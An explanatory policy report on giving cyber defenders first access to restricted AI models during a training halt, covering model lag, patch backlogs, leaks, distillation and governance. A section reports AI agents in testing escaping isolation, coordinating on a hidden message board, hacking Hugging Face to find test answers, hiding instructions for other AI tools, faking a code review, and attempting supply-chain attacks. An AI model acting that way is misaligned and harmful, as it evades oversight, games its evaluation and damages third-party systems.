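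| Open-weight developers (Lyptus Research, in The Decoder) | Length of cyber task a model can complete | About 5.7 months |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.5, after Mythos Preview | An attack on a simulated corporate network | About three weeks at most |
| China (CSIS) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | From none to slightly less than a year |

The open-weight figures are the right ones for attackers who use whatever models they can download. Epoch's four-month estimate is the weakest guide to cyber skills because it covers general ability. Epoch's cyber estimate is two or three months longer, which may mean that open-weight developers find cyber skills harder to match. However, the two estimates come from different tests five months apart.

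AISI's two best results for open-weight models both came from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has few such networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch's October figure gives no sign of further narrowing, but it comes from different tests.

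All of these estimates are based on closed models that open-weight developers have already matched. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight developers stayed six or seven months behind that trend, they would need 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview. That is probably an overestimate, because a competitor can sometimes make the same jump quickly.

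OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, the same month that Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview, and the two models did equally well on "The Last Ones" in AISI's first tests. A well-funded rival can therefore match a model within weeks. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private and put safeguards around it, so criminals may have to wait much longer for unrestricted use of a model this capable.

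The OpenAI case is more relevant to a state with its own laboratories. CSIS reports that, by most estimates, China can already find and exploit unknown flaws in this way or is a little under a year from doing so, though it stresses how hard this is to judge. If China already has them, defender-first access gives no head start against the Chinese state, however slowly open-weight models improve.

The lag also depends on what the attacker has to do. Epoch's cyber benchmarks mostly test building exploits rather than finding flaws. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. In October, Epoch reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. For flaws like these,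 the defenders' head start ends when the fix becomes public, even if no open-weight model could have found the flaw.

### Three kinds of halt

While training continues, developers can renew defenders' head start by giving them each new model first. This keeps attackers behind, though perhaps by only six months. A halt ends this renewal, and how long defenders then stay ahead depends on who obeys it.

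If everyone obeys the halt, including open-weight developers, attackers stop catching up too. Suppose open-weight models are normally six months behind, and a 12-month halt begins two months after defenders get a new model. When training resumes, open-weight developers still have four months of work to do. The head start is then 18 months: two before the halt, 12 during it and four after it. It could be shorter if developers spend the halt collecting chips and planning better training runs. If they closed the gap as soon as training resumed, the head start would be 14 months. If they had caught up before the halt began, the halt would add nothing.

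If only some developers obey the halt, the restricted model loses its advantage at the usual speed. Suppose American companies stop for a year while open-weight developers elsewhere, who start six months behind, continue. If those developers keep their usual pace, they match the frozen American models halfway through the halt. For the second half of the year, anyone can download the best model, so neither attackers nor defenders have a head start. A hospital would still fall behind attackers if rules or contracts kept it on an older approved model. A state that trained a better model and kept it private would also be ahead of defenders.

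Developers outside the halt might also slow down. Ee and Kraprayoon mention that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, and a halt would leave them with no newer American models to copy. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them. By Toner's argument, though, matching the frozen models would keep getting cheaper as long as anyone continued the research.

The third case is a halt that everyone obeys but begins after strong open-weight models are already public. Any general halt starting in late 2026 would fit this case. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a halt cannot restore defenders' head start on anything GLM-5.3 can do. A universal halt could still give defenders a long head start on flaws that only the best closed models can find.

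Defenders in this position would benefit from scanning their software with the best open-weight model as well as the restricted one. Attackers can already find whatever the open-weight model finds, so those flaws should usually be fixed first.

Attackers could also get more out of public models without training new ones. Toner worried that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. These models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got around that. AISI made no special effort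 to improve either open-weight model's performance, so determined attackers could probably do somewhat better.

But money and better tools may not close a large gap. On the 32-step test "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to stay on a long task. If it lacked the skill, cheap tokens would help an attacker less, and the halt would preserve more of the defenders' lead.

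### The share of flaws defenders can fix in time

Suppose defenders fix r flaws a month and users take L months to install each fix. Only the fixes finished in the first H − L months are in place when the head start ends. With a backlog of B flaws, the share protected is

r(H − L)/B

If the result is negative, defenders have protected nothing in time. If it is above 1, they have cleared the whole backlog, so the share is 1.

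Patch the Planet, the open-source repair programme, gives rough numbers for an example. Trail of Bits announced the programme on June 22. By October 25, about four months later, maintainers had accepted 466 patches and 1,529 findings remained, so r is about 117 patches a month. If installation takes one month, a four-month head start leaves three months for repairs, enough for maintainers to accept 351 patches, or about 23% of the backlog. A seven-month head start raises the share to about 46%, and an 18-month head start raises it to 100%.

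Counting from the announcement slightly overstates the pace. The number of new reports on Trail of Bits' dashboard peaked on June 2, so the work had started by then. Counting from June 2 lowers r to about 98. The table's last column also allows three months for installation, though many of the European service providers that ENISA surveyed take longer.

| Head start | 117 fixes a month, 1 month to install | 98 fixes a month, 1 month to install | 98 fixes a month, 3 months to install |
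|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23% | 19% | 6% |
| 7 months | 46% | 38% | 26% |
| 18 months | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A year-long universal halt might extend defenders' head start from seven months to 18. If installation takes one month, defenders need a head start of 14 to 17 months to clear the backlog, depending on the pace. A longer halt would not help further with these flaws. Faster installation matters most when the head start is short. With a four-month head start, cutting installation time from three months to one triples the share protected.

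The calculation assumes that the pace of repair is constant, no new findings arrive and every finding is real. The pace has varied a great deal. Maintainers accepted 37 patches in the first week, but only six in about 11 days after October 25. Trail of Bits adds that the early changes included new tests, security tools and features, so r includes some work that removed no flaw, which overstates the share. But the share is also understated because B includes reports that reviewers had closed and that need no patch.

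New findings are a bigger problem. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to totals that Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, copied from Anthropic's public dashboard. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 99, so the number without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

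Even if Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws in November, the backlog would have been far too large to clear during a short head start. If maintainers release 99 patches a month and installation takes a month, defenders would fix about 13% of the backlog in seven months and about 38% in 18 months. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review and some may be false alarms. Maintainers can also fix the most dangerous flaws first, so fixing the first 13% could remove much more than 13% of the risk.

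### Whether attackers find the same flaws

The formula counts every unfixed flaw as lost when the head start ends, but attackers still have to find it. The chance that they do is the rediscovery rate.

Older estimates come from human researchers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android. It found that at least two people or groups had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The second figure is probably higher because many people search popular browsers at the same time, while the owners of a private collection have good reason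 to keep flaws that others are likely to miss.

Both rates are probably too low when attackers and defenders use similar models, because the flaws a defender finds first tend to be the ones an attacker would find first. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, a defender's first scan finds 26 flaws on average, 25 of them easy. An attacker who scans once with an equally good model has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw, and so finds about half of those 26. After ten scans, the attacker has found about 25 of the 26.

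There is little direct evidence on AI searches. Others had already fixed or publicly discussed 38% of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. Some of those other searchers probably used AI too, but nobody knows how many. Anthropic could provide a better estimate, because its dashboard's count of valid findings includes flaws that someone else had already reported, but it does not publish how many there were.

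Two AI searches of the same project can also find different bugs. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that Patch the Planet had found bugs missed by several audits and "an extensive LLM bug finding campaign". Another said it found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that "countless people" had already searched with AI. These comments show that a determined second searcher can find many bugs that the first one missed, but they don't show how much two searches usually overlap, because Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

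Less overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find only partly helps defenders. With a seven-month head start and the faster repair rate, 827 flaws in the Patch the Planet backlog would remain open. Attackers would find about 47 of them in a year at RAND's rate, about 165 at a 20% rate, and about 314 at the 38% overlap seen in Linux. But if attackers rarely find the flaws in the backlog, they may be finding others that no defender has seen, and clearing the backlog does little to stop those attacks.

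Publishing a fix can also point attackers towards other flaws. During Patch the Planet's first week, Trail of Bits took a day to build an automated process that starts from old, published flaws and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. The process found new flaws with very few false alarms. An attacker with a similar model could do the same with every fix that maintainers publish during a halt. Maintainers therefore have good reason to search the rest of the project for the same mistake before they publish a fix.

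## How restricted access can still help attackers

Attackers may not have to wait for a public model to match the restricted one, although the head-start estimates assume that they will. An attacker can log in to the restricted model through someone else's account, steal its weights, or study the patches and flaw reports that defenders produce with it.

The harm that defender-first access adds is whatever attackers gain from such a leak beyond what they could do already. Suppose a criminal group can break into 40 of 100 targets with an open-weight model and 45 with a public model that sometimes refuses. With a stolen login to the restricted model, it can break into 60. The login has added 15 targets, not 60. Put generally, the added benefit is

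R − max(P, O)

where R is what attackers can achieve with the leaked access, P is what they can get from public models despite the safeguards, and O is what they can do with open-weight models. Once open-weight models catch up, a leak adds nothing, but the restrictions no longer protect anything either.

### Outsiders with a working login

In the best-known case, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and went on using it regularly. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, summarises how the group reportedly did it: one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was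 by using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

Other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg's account. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*), but that statement does not confirm a breach. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group reportedly built simple websites with the model, and that nothing suggested a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The story is credible but unconfirmed, and nobody has linked the group to an attack.

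If Bloomberg's account is right, better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept the group out, because it got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too, so a leak was bound to happen. He also said China must already have broken in, but he was guessing.

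An outsider with a login can use the model but does not have its weights, so the developer can close the account and check what the person did with it. This helps only if somebody notices the access, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic's login rules for approved defenders would also have to apply to its contractors.

The trade in ordinary accounts is much larger. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, a second-hand account of that reporting, adds that resellers set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. These reports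 concern ordinary Claude access, not Mythos. But a shell company also has the registration details that Anthropic asks for when organisations apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access requires proof of past security work, which is harder to fake.

### Approved users who misuse or lose their access

An approved account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because the developer has removed many of the model's refusals. Someone who took over a Daybreak Red account could get GPT-5.6-Cyber to carry out advanced requests that OpenAI's ordinary models nearly always refuse. A dishonest employee at an approved firm can already do this.

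Monitoring is the main safeguard, but security-testing firms routinely send attack requests, so their legitimate work can look like misuse. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to know which systems a firm has permission to attack. Anthropic makes this easier by letting newly approved firms use the model only on their own code and systems, so any other target looks out of place. It also limits the number of users, which leaves fewer accounts to steal. However, it exempts some organisations from its usual monitoring rules, which could make misuse there harder to trace.

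There is little evidence so far that attackers have used restricted models much. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people had access to Mythos for most of that period and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had noticed.

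### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model on their own chips, where the developer can't cut off their access or see what they ask. They can also train it to stop refusing requests. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved defenders use their models without giving them the weights, so those defenders can't leak them, but attackers could still steal the weights from the developer's own network.

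OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own AI agents attacked its internal systems from July 13 to 19 and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. The agents were trying to solve test questions, but a human intruder with similar skills might have looked for model weights instead. OpenAI has since further restricted access to its weights and quarantined those of the model mainly responsible.

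### Training on a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but attackers benefit when a rival distills a model without permission and then publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

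In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Z.ai made GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in AISI's cyber tests, but it is unclear how much of that skill came from copying.

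The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures. China's Commerce Ministry says the accusations have "no factual or legal basis". Some of the claims are specific, though. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports an allegation that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, then passed off the answers as its own. Moonshot declined to comment.

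The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring for accounts that run around the clock. A security team that leaves agents scanning code all night would look much the same. The agencies also suggest that developers give suspected copiers weaker models or less detailed reasoning without telling them. If a developer did this to a hospital by mistake, the hospital might think a weak model's clean report came from the strongest one. Approved defenders should therefore be exempt from secret downgrades, or at least be able to check which model answered them.

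Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation at all. Restricted access can still reduce what rivals copy. Without an approved account, a rival cannot easily collect Mythos's answers about exploits, but it can collect answers on other subjects from Fable, which is the same model with tighter safeguards.

### Published patches and stored findings

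Attackers can also use a restricted model's results without having access to the model, because defender-first access gives them more patches to study. Open-weight models can already turn a published patch into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox fixes, so a stolen Mythos login would add little to that kind of attack. Maintainers cannot hide a change to open-source code by leaving the details out of the announcement, but they can shorten the time between publishing the change and getting the update to users.

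Unpatched findings are more dangerous because users have no update to install. In November, thousands of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. A thief who got those reports would not have to search for the flaws or need a strong model to understand them. Each report also goes to a maintainer, who may be a volunteer with an ordinary e-mail account.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows what can happen when such a collection leaks. Someone had stolen and published an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and WannaCry used it to spread. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed it.

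Finders can reduce this risk by encrypting their reports, giving each maintainer only the findings for their own project, and deleting working exploits once the maintainer has confirmed the flaw. They can also search more slowly, because holding reports of thousands of flaws that nobody has time to fix helps defenders little and makes a theft much more harmful.

### Restricted models compared with what attackers already have

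Critics say that restrictions mainly hinder defenders, because attackers will use open-weight models or whatever else they can get. Attackers do a lot with ordinary tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how attackers used Anthropic's models, drawing on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, and that how well an attacker coordinates the parts of an operation matters more. CyberScoop reports that the cases in Anthropic's September report included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and an exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates.

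These cases show that attackers can cause serious harm without a restricted model. They aren't evidence that attackers prefer open-weight models, since Anthropic can see only how people use its own models.

A restricted model can also lose its lead quickly. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When the forum group got its Mythos login, the model led GPT-5.4 by about 16 percentage points. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. The login may still have kept some of its advantage, because a criminal using GPT-5.5 would also have had to get past its safeguards, which these scores don't measure.

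The case for restrictions is strongest for unknown flaws in well-defended software. GPT-6 Cyber exploited far more Linux flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network attack. Attackers with only open-weight models would gain a great deal from GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI expects its lead over open models to be temporary. In August it wrote that they would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July.

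The critics are therefore right about everyday security work, but not about exploits for unknown flaws, at least until open-weight models catch up. Refusing to explain a published patch or review code slows defenders down and denies attackers very little. Developers could loosen safeguards on everyday work for everyone and save their strictest vetting for exploit development.

### Agents that exceed their task

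A restricted model can also cause harm when no attacker is involved. In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym benchmark, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on July 8 they reached the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They set up a hidden message board inside that service to share discoveries, and began looking for answers to their test questions on other companies' systems.

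Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face using login details they had found online and several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

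OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents using the message board in an ExploitGym test, but decided that they didn't need to stop it. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm, reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). The public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about the earlier warnings and the later attack on the company's own cluster.

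OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, and another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

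Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI had similar trouble, finding 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests, though it knew of no harm. In one case, an agent hid instructions for other AI tools in a change it proposed to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the change. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' cyber filters. The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

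GPT-6 Astra also misbehaved in simulated tests by independent evaluators, creating fake identities and attempting supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI included the results in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes them.

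Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted these findings. By OpenAI's figures, Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. An agent's behaviour evidently depends heavily on the task and setting, so a defender can't use one figure to predict how often it will stray on their network.

Vetting checks whether a person is honest and competent. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would all pass, and none of them asked their agents to attack these outside targets, so defenders need limits on the agent itself. They can block its connections to everything except the systems it is meant to examine, give it login details that work only there, and have someone watch it and stop it if necessary. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the July attack as unsafe, but approved defenders often work with some filters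 removed, so they may not have all of that protection.

Impossible tasks seem to make the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or about 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the attack. A long halt could recreate these conditions if defenders kept running the same models, with ever larger token budgets, on code that had few easy flaws left. An agent should therefore be able to report that it found nothing and stop.

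### How a halt changes the risks

| Source of harm | If every developer obeys the halt | If some developers keep training |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a login | Continues, and a stolen login stays valuable for longer | Continues, but the login loses value as other models catch up |
| Approved users | Continues, and probably grows if developers approve more defenders | Same |
| Stolen weights | No new models to steal, but existing ones stay ahead for longer | Thieves outside the halt can also train the stolen model further |
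| Training on a model's answers | Stops if the halt covers small training runs | Continues, but with no newer models from the halted developers to copy |
| Published patches | Continues with existing models | Continues, and newer models may get better at it |
| Stored findings | May grow at first, then shrink if repairs catch up | Same, but newer models may find more of the flaws independently |
| Agents that exceed their task | No more capable agents, but no better-behaved ones either | Developers outside the halt may release both |

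A halt that everyone obeys makes stolen weights a more serious threat, because a stolen model takes longer to go out of date. In the earlier example, open-weight models are six months behind, and a 12-month halt begins two months after defenders get a new model. Someone who stole the weights when the halt began would have a better model than the public has for 16 months, compared with four months if there were no halt. A state that had given up training would also have more reason to steal, since it could no longer build a better model itself.

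However, a halt could make the weights easier to guard. A developer that isn't training new models can keep the old ones on fewer machines and give fewer employees access to them. A thief would also need chips to run the model. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would put even fairly small clusters under monitoring. A thief in a member country would therefore struggle to run thousands of agents unnoticed, but a state outside the agreement would not face that monitoring.

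## Who controls access during a halt, and what the rules would have to say

During a halt, someone has to decide which defenders may use the strongest models and when their access ends. Developers made most of these decisions in 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its strongest cyber model, and the government then let selected American defenders use it again before anyone else. AI training continued during this period, but the episode gives some idea of how defender-first access would work with a government in charge.

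### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, soon after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell the company that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

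Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the only way to be sure of complying. A rule about foreigners therefore cut off American defenders too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer that had already checked the nationality of its vetted defenders might have been able to keep some of them connected.

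The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) adds that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, the method essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but if its description is right, the government acted because Fable would respond to a request that any software maintainer might make.

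Defenders got their access back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that there were adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo.tv's *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Engadget reports that the group consisted of around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing's members in other countries had to wait until the department lifted the controls on June 30. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so members who still had Mythos Preview could probably use that instead.

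*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, Bloomberg) describes doubts about whether export controls can lawfully govern access to an AI model. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export-control office later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. A halt would make such a process more urgent, because officials would face many similar decisions and defenders would have no newer model to switch to.

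### American rules in force

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which AI models have enough cyber skill to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

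Developers can refuse. The section on models also rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, but the Commerce Department still required one under export law. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the framework as "voluntary in form". Government requests can strongly influence developers even without a licence rule. In late June, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked it to, according to Ghaffary and Eastland.

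The 30-day review would do little during a long halt, because it applies before a release and developers would soon have nothing new to release. It could still apply to models trained but not released when the halt began, and those may be the models that led to the halt. Two other parts of the order would stay useful. One directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The other sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and decide which patches come first. But both parts depend on available funds, and the order doesn't give hospitals a right to use a model.

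A separate directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers military and intelligence users. Signed on June 5, it promises national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. A developer that withdrew a dangerous model during a halt might therefore have to keep it running for military and intelligence users even after cutting off others, such as hospitals.

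Neither directive obliges a developer to serve defenders outside government. In July, the White House also launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, which brings government and industry together on cyber defence. Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, thinks the initiative has not yet fixed the access problem (Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). He acknowledges that his company has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

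### Bills and proposals

The AI Cyber Defense Act is only a bill. According to MeriTalk, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced it on October 22, and it went to the House science committee. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for defensive AI. NIST would have 180 days to set up the group and another year to publish the standards. Defenders could wait about 18 months for the standards after the bill became law, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six or seven months.

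OpenAI wants binding rules. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In the October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control (OpenAI). It also describes the leading laboratories acting together on pacing, backed by government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. OpenAI supports compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. These are aims, and they don't specify who would keep access to existing models.

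The proposal closest to guaranteeing defenders' access comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the differential access framework. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, proposes that the government negotiate agreements with developers covering both current and future models, so that priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators keep their access as models improve. Such agreements could also require developers to keep serving them during a halt. The memo also recommends including cheaper models, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. An earlier IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, recommends incentives for developers that support important defenders.

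BSA, a software industry group, prefers a voluntary process. Its paper *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* calls for one predictable procedure with published criteria, coordinated across countries, instead of case-by-case decisions. The June suspension supports this argument, since Anthropic received its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to act at once. But a voluntary process cannot stop a developer that wants to release its model to everyone, and software companies would probably get much of the early access.

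### Control by developers, governments or an international body

Developers know the most about their models and how people use them. They can see a suspicious series of requests and close the account within minutes. They know less than the government about who is under threat. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that the government has classified intelligence and knows more about which essential services depend on which systems. A developer also has no power over its competitors, and it may favour customers who pay. It would have more reason to do so during a halt, when access to existing models would be most of what it had left to sell.

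A national government can compel every developer in its territory, and along with access it can provide funding and order organizations to install patches. It is likely to put its own agencies and citizens first, as the June suspension showed. It could also use access to punish a company. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation. The export order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but a company suing the government has reason to worry when the same administration can block access to its best product.

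An international body could apply the same limits in several countries, which no single government can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement they propose would have an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others. The council would know where the chips were and what kind of work they were doing, but it would have little basis for judging whether a particular water company needed Mythos.

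It could also favour its members. Two rival powers might decide which of a small country's hospitals could use the best models. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and that its inspections could leak sensitive information. Even so, the idea of an international brake has support inside the industry. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have called for a body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

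The best arrangement would probably divide the work among the international body, governments and developers. The international body would set limits that every country must follow and check that they do. Governments would approve defenders under published criteria and offer a quick appeal to anyone they refused. Developers would run the accounts and suspend any that showed signs of misuse. Three layers of approval could be very slow, though, so a hospital that already had access should keep it unless one of the three decides to withdraw it.

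### Clauses of a halt agreement

A halt agreement that doesn't cover existing models would leave decisions about access to whoever controls them. These are the main questions an agreement would have to settle, with one possible rule for each.

| Question | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Every model, released or not, that scores above a published level on agreed cyber tests, plus all later versions of it | A developer could make a model look weak by testing it with poor tools |
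| May developers train these models further for defence? | Only in runs that inspectors approve beforehand and test afterwards | A better defensive model is also more dangerous if someone steals it |
| Who counts as a defender? | People responsible for software or a system, and anyone they hire, for work on that software or system | Researchers who look for flaws in other people's software need a separate route |
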